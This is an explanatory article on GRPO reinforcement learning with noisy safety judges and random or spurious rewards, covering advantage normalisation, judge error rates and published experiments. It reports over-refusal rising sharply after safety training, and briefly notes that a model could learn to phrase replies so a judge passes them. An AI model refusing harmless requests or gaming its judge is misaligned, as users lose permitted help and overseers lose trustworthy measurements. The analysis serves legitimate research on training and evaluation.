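# Noisy Judges, Random Rewards and Safety Gains from GRPO Training

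## How GRPO uses a judge's score, and the question a noisy judge raises

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods that train a system by scoring its attempts and making high-scoring ones more frequent. Developers apply it to large language models late in training, once the models can write fluent text. The model (the "policy") writes an answer, something assigns the answer a number (the "reward"), and the training program adjusts the model's weights.

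The reward used to come mostly from people, or from a second model fitted to people's comparisons. In mathematics and programming, a program now often sets the reward by comparing the final answer with an answer key or running the code against tests. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty checks, describes automatic checking as the basis of most open reasoning models. Safety has no answer key, because whether a reply about medication doses or locks helps someone do harm is a matter of judgement. Developers therefore often use another language model, a safety judge, to score replies, and the judge is often wrong.

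Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method for this kind of training, compares several answers to the same prompt and reinforces the ones that score better. On some open models, it raises mathematics scores even when the rewards are random. So when a model becomes safer after GRPO training with an unreliable judge, the judge's scores are not necessarily the cause.

### One training step

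GRPO comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper on an open mathematics model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its predecessor, proximal policy optimization (PPO), needs an extra network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate the policy's expected score. The trainer needs that estimate to tell whether an answer did better or worse than usual. GRPO drops the extra network and uses the average score of a group of answers as the estimate.

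A step begins with one prompt $x$. The policy writes $G$ answers $y_1,\dots,y_G$ to it, choosing words with some randomness so that the answers differ. DeepSeek used 64 answers per prompt. Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Reward*, used 8 when they trained two small chat models against a commercial safety judge. The judge gives each answer a score $r_i$, in the simplest case 1 for safe and 0 for harmful. The training program then converts each score into an advantage, the answer's score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

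$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r},\qquad \bar r=\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}r_j,\qquad \sigma_r=\sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}(r_j-\bar r)^2}$$

Every token (word or piece of a word) in an answer gets that answer's advantage, because the judge scores only the whole. Tokens in answers with a positive advantage should become likelier, and tokens in answers with a negative one less likely. To control how far, GRPO tracks for each token the ratio between its probability under the policy now and its probability when the policy wrote the answer:

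$$\rho_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x,\,y_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_{i,t}\mid x,\,y_{i,<t})}$$

The program then changes the weights $\theta$ so as to increase

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t}\Big(\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}]\Big)\right]$$

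The part with the minimum is the clipping rule. Suppose a token had probability 0.50 in a well-scored answer. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, the value Lee and colleagues used, raising that probability increases the objective only up to 0.60. In a badly scored answer, lowering it increases the objective only down to 0.40. If the probability has moved the wrong way, the full correction still applies. Updates from other prompts can still carry a token past these limits, since clipping only removes the gain in the objective from going further.

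Clipping also has no effect on the first update after sampling, because the current policy and the old one are still identical, so every ratio equals 1 and is within the clipping limits. It can take effect only when the trainer makes several updates from one batch of answers. DeepSeek made a single update per batch, as did Lee and colleagues.

The last term is an optional penalty for drifting from a reference model, usually the policy before training. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's token probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and is zero when the two agree. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the penalty's weight. DeepSeek set $\beta$ to 0.04, and some trainers leave the term out, as in the version of the objective in *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026). On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, Lee and colleagues measured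 a median drift of 0.06 per token with $\beta=0.01$, compared with 0.27 to 0.40 with $\beta=0.001$.

Suppose a judge scores six of eight answers to a harmful request as safe (1) and two as harmful (0). The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.75\times0.25}\approx0.433$. Each safe answer gets an advantage of $(1-0.75)/0.433\approx+0.58$, and each harmful one gets $(0-0.75)/0.433\approx-1.73$. The eight advantages add up to zero, as they do in every group, so they reflect how each answer scored relative to the others and not how good the group was overall.

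If one of the six passed answers is actually harmful, GRPO still pushes it up by $+0.58$, the same as the five safe ones. If the judge instead wrongly flagged one of the two flagged answers, that safe answer gets a push of $-1.73$, three times as large. The rarer verdict in a group always gets the larger push. With seven passes and one flag, the flagged answer gets about $-2.65$. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as a known bias of dividing by the standard deviation, which gives more weight to prompts whose answers hardly vary.

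Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the scale of the scores. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* that shifting or rescaling the rewards beforehand leaves the update unchanged. So when a judge returns a probability instead of a yes or no, tiny differences can produce full-sized advantages. Lee and colleagues found a typical spread of only 0.06 within groups early in training when the judge's probability served as the reward. If all eight answers are about equally safe, GRPO reinforces those that the judge scores a few hundredths higher, whether because of their wording or something else.

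### Groups that produce no update

If the judge gives all eight answers the same score, whether it passes or fails them all, each score equals the mean and every advantage is zero. (The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations add a small constant to it to avoid dividing by zero.) The group then has no effect on the model, except that the penalty term may still pull the model towards the reference model.

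If the reward never varies, no group contributes to the gradient. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) confirmed this in *Spurious Rewards* with a run where the reward was always 0. The gradients vanished and the model did not change. A judge that approved everything would have the same effect, regardless of how safe the model was at the start.

Silent groups are also common with good judges. *RePO* (2025) lists the usual causes: prompts that are too easy, prompts that are too hard, and a policy whose answers have grown too alike. In safety training, the prompts are too easy for a model that already refuses most harmful requests. If it answers safely 95% of the time and a perfect judge returns only 0 or 1, about two-thirds of groups of eight answers are silent ($0.95^8\approx0.66$). Lee and colleagues found that, on Llama, 92% of the groups for harmful prompts were silent when they rounded the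 judge's output to 0 or 1, and 70 to 75% when they used its probability.

An imperfect judge causes updates in some groups that would otherwise produce none, and those updates are not always useful. When all eight answers are truly safe, only a judging error can cause an update under a 0-or-1 reward. If the judge has a 5% chance of wrongly flagging each safe answer, about a third of such groups produce an update, and each of those updates pushes down a safe answer. With coin-toss rewards, all eight tosses agree in only 1 of 128 groups on average, so nearly every group produces an update, but none of the updates carries any information about the answers.

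### How often a judge is wrong, and in which direction

A false pass is a harmful answer that the judge scores as safe. A false alarm is a safe answer that the judge scores as harmful. Write $e_{\text{pass}}$ for the share of harmful answers that the judge passes and $e_{\text{alarm}}$ for the share of safe answers that it flags. The signal strength of the judge is

$$J=1-e_{\text{pass}}-e_{\text{alarm}}$$

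Statisticians call this quantity Youden's index, and it is central to the theory of noisy rewards in *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026). It equals the share of safe answers the judge passes minus the share of harmful answers it passes. A perfect judge has $J=1$. One that passes a fifth of harmful answers and flags a tenth of safe ones has $J=0.7$. At $J=0$ the judge passes safe and harmful answers equally often, so its verdict carries no information, and below zero it passes harmful answers more often than safe ones.

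The link to training is short. Let $s$ be 1 for an answer that is truly safe and 0 for one that is not. If the judge's errors depend on nothing but $s$, the average score of an answer is

$$\mathbb{E}[r\mid s]=e_{\text{pass}}+J\,s$$

Subtracting the group's mean cancels the constant $e_{\text{pass}}$ and leaves the true difference between safe and harmful answers multiplied by $J$. Cai and colleagues, who prove the formula for answer checkers, acknowledge that the condition is a strong assumption, since real errors often depend on what an answer contains.

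$J$ has two further limits. First, a judge that approves everything and a judge that tosses a coin both have $J=0$, but they affect training differently. The first gives every answer in a group the same score, so GRPO learns nothing from any group, while the second gives mixed scores in almost every group, so GRPO still updates the model. Second, counting false passes requires a correct verdict for each answer, which comes from an answer key in mathematics but from a person's label in safety. Two annotators labeled 200 answers for Lee and colleagues, about half of them chosen because automatic judges had disagreed or been unsure. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.21, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement. Uncertainty in the labels makes any estimate of $J$ for a safety judge uncertain too.

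"False positive" has opposite meanings in the two literatures that meet here. In work on answer checkers, "positive" means accepted, so a false positive is a wrong answer that passed (a false pass). In work on safety filters, "positive" usually means that the filter detected harm, so a false positive is a harmless text that it flagged (a false alarm). The judge in the experiments of Lee and colleagues decides whether a response is harmful, so its "true" corresponds to a checker's "incorrect". $J$ is the same under either convention because it subtracts both error rates, but the meaning of a claim about one kind of error depends on the convention. Gupta and Joshi conclude that false positives are worse than false negatives at equal $J$. For a safety judge, this means that false passes are worse than false alarms, but a reader used to safety filters would take it to mean the opposite.

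### Noisy, spurious and random rewards

A noisy reward, as the term is used here, is informative but sometimes wrong, with $J$ between 0 and 1. Most safety judges presumably give rewards of this kind. A spurious reward has little, no or negative relation to the quality the trainer wants. Shao and colleagues built several spurious rewards to see how little supervision GRPO needs. Their format reward gave 1 to any mathematics answer containing a filled-in answer box, whatever was in the box. Their incorrect reward gave 1 only to answers that matched a label known to be wrong. Their random reward, the extreme case, gave each answer a 1 with a fixed probability, usually one half, regardless of its content.

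A reward can be inaccurate without being random. A judge with $J=0.3$ makes many mistakes but, unlike a coin flip, still favours safe answers on average. A spurious reward need not be random either. The format reward consistently favours one kind of answer, but not the kind anyone was trying to produce. The same scoring rule can also be spurious on some prompts and informative on others. Rewarding any answer that opens with an apology would be a crude but useful safety signal on requests for help with a crime, where apologies tend to introduce refusals, but a harmful one on requests for a recipe.

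### Two questions inside one

Measuring a safety gain takes at least two numbers. The attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests to which the model gives a harmful answer. A model that refuses everything scores zero, so researchers also measure over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that the model refuses, often using requests that only sound dangerous. When Lee and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model from Alibaba, with their judge's probability as the reward, its attack success rate on the HarmBench test fell from 24% to about 5% in both runs. On a hard set of harmless requests, refusals rose from 18% to 48% in one run and 77% in the other. Much of the fall in attack success may therefore reflect a greater tendency to refuse requests in general.

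Suppose attack success falls and over-refusal doesn't change. Whether the judge caused the improvement and whether the model could already behave this way are separate questions.

One question is where the safe behaviour came from. The model may have had it before training, perhaps as a refusal in one of every twenty answers, or may have learned it during training. The first is much more likely with GRPO, which can reinforce only answers that the policy has written. In the analysis by Rad and colleagues, a kind of answer that starts with zero probability stays at zero. But a safe reply that turns up once in a hundred answers appears in about 8% of groups of eight, and a judge that reliably picks it out can make it the usual reply. The analysis also treats each kind of answer to a prompt as a separate option, whereas a real network shares its weights across prompts, so a refusal that GRPO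 reinforces on one request may spread to another where the model had never refused. Whether that counts as new learning is partly a matter of definition.

The other question is what selected the behaviour. The judge's scores may have done so because they carried information about safety. Or the training procedure may have favoured the behaviour regardless of the scores, for example through the clipping rule, to which Shao and colleagues attribute part of the random-reward effect. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a study of training with coin-toss rewards, describes how the prompt can still draw useful behaviour out of the model, which some of the random updates then happen to reinforce.

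More than one of these answers can be true. For example, a judge can select a refusal that the model could already produce, so the gain depends on both the model and the judge. Showing that an untrained model sometimes refuses therefore does not show that the judge had no effect, and a correlation between the judge's scores and true safety does not show that the judge was needed. The narrower claim to test is that the gain would have been smaller if the scores had carried no information about the answers.

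Researchers have given broadly three accounts of what to expect from a noisy judge. The first is that training mainly draws out behaviour the model already had, so even an uninformative reward can sometimes produce much of the improvement. In the best-known evidence for this, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on a mathematics test from random rewards, against 29.1 from correct ones. The second is the theory of Rad and colleagues, according to which a judge whose errors depend only on whether an answer is truly safe still moves the policy in the right direction as long as $J$ is above zero, and noise mostly slows training. In the third account, the average error rate matters much less than whether false passes follow some feature of the answer that the policy can learn to produce. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) supports this account with experiments on deliberately faulty checkers.

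## The view that training draws out behaviour the model already had

On this view, GRPO mostly changes how often a model does things it could already do, so a model can improve even when the reward is very poor. The strongest evidence comes from mathematics. Shao and colleagues (June 2025, revised February 2026; ICML 2026) found that every reward in their main comparison raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by at least 13 points.

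### The reward comparison

Qwen2.5-Math-7B is a base model, meaning one not yet tuned to follow instructions, that Alibaba trained further on mathematics. Shao and colleagues trained it for 300 steps on a public set of mathematics problems, changing only the reward between runs. The model wrote 16 answers to each problem, and they updated it eight times on each batch of 1,024 answers, with no penalty for drifting from the original model. The main test was MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems on which the model scored 49.4% before this training.

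The standard reward gave 1 to answers that matched the key, and it raised accuracy by 29.1 points. The majority-vote reward used the untrained model's most common answer in 64 attempts at each training problem as the label, right or wrong, and raised accuracy by 27.1 points. The incorrect reward used only the problems where the most common answer was wrong, and it gave 1 to answers that repeated the mistake. Correct answers to those problems never earned a point, so $J$ was below zero, but accuracy still rose by 24.1 points. Coin-toss rewards added 21.4 points, and the format reward, given for any filled-in answer box, added 13.8.

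Shao and colleagues offer two guesses about why rewarding wrong answers helps. Many of the wrong labels are close to the right value, so a response that matches one may contain mostly sound reasoning. The incorrect reward may also work as a format reward, because a response can match a label only if it gives a readable result.

Neither guess explains the gains from random rewards. Nathan Lambert, a co-author, points out in Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* that the random reward is the only one of these rewards that doesn't depend on what the model wrote. Gains eventually reached 15 to 20 points whether training rewarded 70%, 50%, 30% or 0.1% of answers. At 0.1%, about one in 63 groups of 16 answers contains a rewarded answer, and the other groups provide no training signal. Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to GRPO's clipping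 rule, which in their analysis favours whatever the model already tends to do. Other researchers dispute this, and *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that data contamination makes such results unreliable.

The ranking of the weaker rewards depends on when training stops. After 150 steps, the model had reached 71.4% with the format reward and 65.0% with random rewards. By step 300 the order had reversed, with format at roughly 63% and random at roughly 71%. The 13.8-point gain for format is therefore smaller than its gain at step 150.

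### Code reasoning

Shao and colleagues then looked for a behaviour that all these rewards might be making more common, and found one in how Qwen2.5-Math-7B solves problems. Asked for the distance between two points, the model may write a short Python program and then write out what it would print, to 15 decimal places, although the model cannot run code. They call this code reasoning and count an answer as using it if it contains the word "python". Before training, 65.0% of the model's MATH-500 answers contained the word.

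Answers that included code were right 60.9% of the time. For answers in words alone, the paper's table of models gives 35.0%, but its introduction gives 28.0%, and only the lower figure is consistent with the overall score of 49.4%. The gap is large either way, but the model might turn to code on the problems it finds easier, so the gap doesn't prove that code helps.

With every reward except the random one, code use rose to around 90% within about 15 steps, and accuracy rose with it. With random rewards, code use rose more slowly, to 95.6%. To see how much of the improvement came from switching to code, Shao and colleagues sorted the 500 test problems by whether the model used code before training and after 150 steps. Problems where the model switched from words to code accounted for 58.3% of the net gain in correct answers.

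That figure is an average over all five rewards, including the correct one, and the results differ a great deal between rewards. The last column below is calculated from the paper's counts for each reward.

| Reward | Accuracy at step 150 | Answers using code at step 150 | Share of the gain from problems that switched to code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 78.2% | 47% | 25% |
| Majority vote | 76.4% | 72% | 50% |
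| Incorrect labels | 73.6% | 86% | 59% |
| Format | 71.4% | 93% | 75% |
| Random | 65.0% | 82% | 82% |

With random rewards, switching to code explains most of the improvement. Accuracy fell by about three points on problems that the model answered in code both before and after training. With correct rewards, the largest share of the gain (about 43%) came from problems that the model answered in words both before and after training, where accuracy rose from 28% to 88%. Code use under correct rewards rose early and then fell below its starting level, while reasoning in words kept improving. Shao and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model was learning something real. This is plausible, because a switch to code can't explain the gain on problems that the model answered in words both times.

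The effect of a switch in style is easier to test by forcing it. Shao and colleagues made each model begin its answer with "Let's solve this using Python", without changing any weights. Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 49.4% to 64.4%, about 70% of the gain from random rewards, and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B rose from 36.2% to 60.4%. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 36.8% to 15.2%. They also trained models with a reward of 1 for any answer containing "python". Within 20 steps, more than 99% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers used code. The two Qwen2.5-Math models gained at least as much from this training as they had from the prompt, while other models gained little.

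Forbidding code gave a more mixed result. In these runs, answers earned reward only if they met the original criterion and avoided the word "python". The format reward then no longer helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B, as the code explanation predicts. But the incorrect reward worked as well as before on MATH-500 and lost only part of its gain on harder tests, and the correct reward still worked. The June 2025 version reports no such run for random rewards, where it would have been most informative.

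So code can't be the full explanation, and Shao and colleagues present it as a case study. They found a second habit that is easy to draw out. Qwen2.5-Math models often get stuck repeating themselves, and a reward that only penalised repetition also raised their scores. The untrained model's score also depends on the prompt. Putting a paragraph of meaningless Latin placeholder text before each question raised it by 19.4 points, to 68.8%. This supports the view, since the ability was clearly there already, but it also means that some of the gain from training is recovery from a prompt that suited the model badly.

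### Where the effect runs out

Shao and colleagues repeated the comparison on eight more models, and the results depended heavily on the model. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved with every reward except the random one. The two OLMo models, from the Allen Institute for AI, gained significantly only when rewarded for correct answers. Across the Llama and OLMo models, spurious rewards mostly left accuracy flat or lowered it. Two published training methods that need very little supervision also worked on Qwen models and often failed elsewhere.

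The paper's explanation is that training can only amplify behaviour the model already has. Llama models and the base OLMo model wrote no code on these problems. Qwen2.5-7B wrote code in 92.2% of its answers, but only 39.9% of those answers were right, compared with 61.5% of its answers without code. Switching from code to words produced 93.9% of its average gain. Random rewards that reinforce the usual behaviour would not help this model, because its usual behaviour was the less accurate one.

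Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had previously been through reinforcement learning, barely improved with any reward, including the correct one. Shao and colleagues suspect that the earlier training had already produced the easy gains.

The effect also shrinks on new problems. On the 2024 edition of AIME, a hard American competition for school students, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained about 10 points from the format, incorrect and random rewards, compared with 15.3 from correct rewards. On the 2025 edition, written after the knowledge cutoff of every model in the study, rewards other than correct answers changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Each edition has only 30 questions, so differences under about two points may mean nothing. The drop is consistent with spurious rewards bringing out stored knowledge, but also with contamination of the older tests.

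Lambert takes the results as support for what he calls the elicitation theory of post-training, in which late training extracts useful behaviour from the pretrained model. He limits the claim to the small training runs that academic groups can afford. In his Interconnects essay, he expects much larger runs to teach new behaviour, and gives the example of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, which searched for information in a way earlier models never had. The Qwen2.5-Math result is therefore weak evidence about reinforcement learning at the scale of the leading laboratories.

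### Gains that come from answer format

Some apparent improvement may involve no change in the answers. Test software usually searches a model's text for its answer, often in an answer box, and counts a correct answer in the wrong place as a mistake. In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) measured this effect by scoring the same outputs twice, once with the extraction programs in public test code and once with a program that accepts a stated answer in the box or in the text.

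The main result covers four public pairs of models, each a base model and its successor trained by reinforcement learning on correct mathematics rewards. On multiple-choice tests outside mathematics, the public grading programs showed an average gain of 22.5 points, while a more tolerant program showed 4.0. In the pooled results, 82% of the reported gain came from answer format, or 77% when independent language models read the answers instead. This happened because the trained models boxed their answers more often. Among the readable answers from all the pairs that could be compared, 58% of the trained models' answers contained a box, compared with 27% of the base models' answers.

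The figure has limited scope. Lyu chose the prompts and did not reproduce any published evaluation, and all four pairs come from one family of 7-billion-parameter releases. On a 32-billion-parameter model trained by a different recipe, the format share was 2.1%, with an interval from −18.5% to 19.9%. The share also depends on the program used. It was 56% with the program that also reads letters in the text and about 84% with programs that read only the box.

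On MATH-500 and a similar test, both models in each pair boxed nearly all their readable answers, and the format gain was close to zero. So Lyu's result does not explain away the gains from spurious rewards. Format may still account for part of them, because in the experiments of Shao and colleagues the test software could read only 78.9% of the untrained model's answers. If the unreadable ones were right as often as the others, counting them would add about 13 points. The true figure is probably lower, since some of them may never have reached an answer. The prompt with the most readable answers (93.1%) also scored lower than the Latin placeholder (84.1% readable), at 61.6% against 68.8%.

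Safety tests have a similar weakness. A model could learn to phrase its replies so that the test's judge rates them as safe, which would lower the measured attack success rate even if the replies gave attackers just as much help.

### From code reasoning to refusal

Instruction-tuned chat models usually refuse many harmful requests before any further safety training. If GRPO amplifies refusal in these models as it amplified code reasoning in Qwen2.5-Math, refusals would become more common for reasons that have little to do with the judge's verdicts. Attack success would then fall, and a poor judge could appear to work. This is an inference from the mathematics results. Shao and colleagues, Lambert and Lyu do not make it, and none of them tested refusal.

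The effect could be large. Before Lee and colleagues trained it, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct already responded safely to about three-quarters of the HarmBench requests. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers that used code reasoning from 65.0% to 95.6%. A similar shift in safe replies would bring attack success down to a few per cent, about what Lee and colleagues reached with a real judge. The size of the drop alone therefore can't show whether their judge contributed to it.

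The analogy also predicts that over-refusal should stay level or fall. If training only strengthens the usual response, it should strengthen refusal on harmful requests and helpfulness on harmless ones, because most models answer most harmless requests. In the runs by Lee and colleagues, over-refusal instead rose steeply. A judge that favours refusals in general would explain this better, as would refusals spreading from harmful prompts to harmless ones because the model uses the same weights for both.

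The analogy also predicts harm on some prompts. Jailbreaks are prompts written to get around a model's refusals, and the model's usual response to a successful one is to comply. An uninformative reward that strengthens the usual response would make the model comply more often, much as strengthening the use of code would have hurt Qwen2.5-7B. The same goes for a model that has never learned to refuse. In both cases, a fall in attack success would be hard to explain unless the scores contained some information.

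The comparison is weakest for instruction-tuned models that have already had a lot of training. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had almost nothing left for any reward to draw out, and the same may be true of safety in a chat model that already refuses nearly every plain harmful request. The amount of safe behaviour left to draw out differs between models and has to be measured on the prompts used in the safety test.

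## The view that a judge's signal survives random error

On this view, the judge's scores still guide training even when many of them are wrong. Random errors favour no particular answer, so they tend to cancel out over many updates, while correct verdicts all push the same way. Training therefore moves in the same direction as it would with a perfect judge, but more slowly. The argument covers only errors that, among equally safe answers, don't depend on what the answer says. Most of the evidence for it comes from mathematics and programming.

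### How noise scales the update

An answer's expected score, as before, is $e_{\text{pass}}+J\,s$, with $s=1$ for a safe answer and $s=0$ for a harmful one. If a share $a$ of the policy's answers to some prompt are safe, the average score in a large group is $e_{\text{pass}}+J\,a$, and subtracting it leaves

$$\mathbb{E}[r-\bar r\mid s]=J\,(s-a)$$

A perfect judge would give an average push of $s-a$. The noisy judge multiplies this by $J$, so the push keeps its direction as long as $J$ is positive.

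GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which noise changes too. An answer passes with probability $q=e_{\text{pass}}+J\,a$, so in a large group the standard deviation is $\sigma=\sqrt{q(1-q)}$. The expected difference in advantage between a safe and a harmful answer is then

$$\mathbb{E}[A\mid\text{safe}]-\mathbb{E}[A\mid\text{harmful}]=\frac{J}{\sigma}$$

This gap is the central quantity in Rad and colleagues' theory. It is exactly $J$ times a perfect judge's gap in Dr. GRPO ("Done Right GRPO"), a variant that subtracts the group's mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation $\sigma$. In GRPO, the ratio is not exactly $J$ because $\sigma$ depends on the error rates.

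### Learning, drift and collapse

Rad and colleagues turn the gap into an equation for how the policy changes. Let $p$ be the share of bad answers to a prompt and $\eta$ the learning rate. In the simplest version, with one kind of good answer and one kind of bad,

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

Everything on the right except $J$ is positive, so bad answers die out if $J$ is positive and take over if it is negative. When $J$ is zero, the equation predicts no change, but a real policy still changes at random because each update uses only a handful of answers. The paper compares this to genetic drift, the random change in gene frequencies in a small population.

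Noise then slows training but doesn't change its end point, which is how "Rate or Fate?" answers the question in its title. Training with a judge of $J=0.5$ would take roughly twice as many steps as training with a perfect one.

To test the prediction, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small general-purpose model, to write Python programs. They used about 10,000 problems, groups of eight answers and no penalty for drifting from the original model. Unit tests checked whether each program was correct, and the training code flipped each verdict at random at chosen error rates. After 1,410 steps, they measured the share of 594 new problems that the model solved on its first attempt, averaged over five runs. Before this training, the model solved 12.8%.

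| $J$ | False-pass rate | False-alarm rate | Problems solved | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.70 | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0 | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.16% | −12.6 |

The results fall in the order the theory predicts, with the change of sign at about $J=0$. Training stopped while the noisy runs were still behind, so the claim about where they end up is untested, and the paper leaves their final accuracy open. The last row fits the theory badly. The speed of change depends on the size of $J$, so a $J$ of −0.1 should cause a slow decline, but the model lost nearly all its ability. Rad and colleagues suggest that the failing model wrote longer and longer answers, which the software cut off and scored as zero, making the true $J$ lower than the one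 they had set.

Coin-toss rewards added almost nothing in the run at $J=0$, but this is weaker evidence against the elicitation view than it looks, because Shao and colleagues also found that general-purpose Qwen2.5 models gained nothing from random rewards. Their large gain came from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and the equation has no term that would produce it. Gupta and Joshi conclude from the studies on both sides that a strong enough habit in the model can override the prediction based on $J$.

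The theory also implies that, even with a perfect judge, the kind of good answer that is most common at the start of training eventually crowds out the others. A harmful request usually has several safe replies, such as a flat refusal, a refusal with an explanation, or a harmless answer to part of the question. If flat refusal is the most common at the start, the theory predicts that training will converge on it whenever the judge scores all of them as equally safe. Part of the over-refusal seen after safety training could come from this convergence rather than from judge errors.

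### Whether false passes or false alarms cost more

The two runs at $J=0.3$ differ only in the kind of error, and the one with false passes gained about half as much. Rad and colleagues therefore call false passes especially dangerous. The gap $J/\sigma$ accounts for the difference, but it also implies that which kind of error does more harm depends on how good the model already is.

At the start of training, about 13% of the programs were correct. A judge that makes only false alarms, at a rate of 0.70, passes about 4% of programs. Because passes are rare, the standard deviation of the rewards is small and each pass gets a large normalized reward. A judge that makes only false passes at the same rate passes about 74%, and most of those programs are incorrect. In a large group, the gap in normalized reward between correct and incorrect programs is 1.56 for the first judge and 0.68 for the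 second. An exact calculation for groups of eight gives 0.75 and 0.60.

Once more than half of the answers are right, the order reverses, and the judge with false alarms has the smaller gap. With 90% of answers right and groups of eight, its gap is 0.60, compared with 0.76 for the judge with false passes. This is consistent with the paper's long-run analysis, in which bad answers decline as $1/t^2$ without false alarms but only as $1/t$ with them. Rad and colleagues present their experiment as support for this analysis, although the experimental result went the other way, presumably because the model was still wrong most of the time.

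Chat models already give mostly safe answers when safety training starts, so a safety judge's random false alarms should do more harm than its random false passes. False passes may still be worse, because a model can learn to cause them.

### What the drift penalty changes

Rad and colleagues left out the penalty for moving away from the original model. When they add it, noise does change where training ends up. The reward pushes the model away from the original with a force proportional to $J$, the penalty pulls it back, and training settles where the two balance. With a weaker signal, the model settles closer to the original, and at $J=0$ it doesn't change.

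El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, prove a similar result using a different method. In their idealised version of GRPO, training with a penalty still improves on the original model as long as $J$ is positive, but it converges to a strictly lower accuracy than training with clean rewards.

The difference in the theorem can be very small. Each round sets the odds of a correct answer to the original model's odds multiplied by $\exp(J/(\beta\sigma))$, where $\beta$ is the penalty's weight. With DeepSeek's $\beta$ of 0.04 and a $J$ of 0.78, the exponent is at least 39, so both endpoints are practically 100% for any prompt on which the original model sometimes succeeds. The lower endpoint would matter if the penalty were much heavier, but with a light penalty, a noisy run that falls short has more likely run out of steps.

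### Experiments that flip rewards at random

The most striking result on noise tolerance comes from Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), who flipped rewards question by question in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*. According to Gupta and Joshi, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500 with the rewards for 40% of questions flipped ($J = 0.2$), compared with 75.85% without noise. With 50% flipped ($J = 0$), it didn't learn.

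Lv and colleagues trained with PPO, which doesn't compare answers within a group, so their result is weaker evidence about GRPO. Their starting score of 4.82% is also oddly low. Shao and colleagues' figures for Qwen2.5-7B imply that it solves about 42% of such problems before training, so the prompt or grading program in Lv and colleagues' study probably hid much of the model's ability. A large part of the improvement may be recovery of that ability, which requires little information from the reward.

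The result also depends on the model. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues flipped 30% of the questions. $J$ was 0.4 in that run, twice its value in the Qwen run that nearly matched clean training, and the theory predicts only slower learning at 0.4. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a model, 44 use a Qwen model. The general impression that training tolerates noise therefore rests largely on the Qwen family, which gains most from rewards with no information.

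How the errors are spread over a group also matters. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, studied this separately from the error rate by training Qwen3 8B and other models on 374 short Python problems. The reward was the share of three unit tests that a program passed. They flipped test results in four ways: for a whole group at once, for one test across the whole group, for one answer, or for a single test of a single answer.

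Flipping whole groups did little harm at rates up to 30%. Over two late checks, Qwen3 8B stayed within one point of clean training at every rate up to 20% and lost about two points at 30%. Performance fell substantially from 40% on. The small differences at lower rates are within the uncertainty. At 20%, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, and the validation set has only 90 problems. A separate penalty for leaving out the code block, which the noise did not affect, also gave the model some reliable signal at every noise level.

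Flipping individual results lowered scores more than flipping whole groups at the same rate. With 10% flipped, the best score of Qwen3 8B fell by 0.9 points for whole groups, 3.6 for single answers and 4.6 for single tests. The best score of GLM4 9B fell by 0.5, 3.9 and 3.0 points, respectively. The figures for single answers and single tests come from only one or two runs each, so their exact size is uncertain.

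Flipping whole groups and flipping single answers give each answer the same expected score but different expected advantages, because scores are normalised within each group. Flipping a whole group reverses every comparison within it, and so reverses every advantage exactly. If 20% of groups are flipped, each flipped group cancels one correct group, and the average advantage is 60% of its error-free value. Flipping one answer changes how it compares with the others, and dividing by the standard deviation then spreads the error over the group.

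Judges with the same error rates can also produce updates that vary by different amounts. Suppose a judge makes each kind of error 10% of the time, and its errors are shared across a group. If one random draw decides whether all of the group's verdicts flip, 90% of groups give the correct update and 10% give its reverse. If each kind of error has its own draw, 81% give the correct update, 1% give its reverse, and 18% give no update because every answer gets the same score. Both judges average 80% of the error-free update, but the second judge's updates have half the variance. With separate draws, it also makes no difference which rate belongs to false passes. Plesner and colleagues point out that their runs with unequal rates therefore can't show which kind of error is worse.

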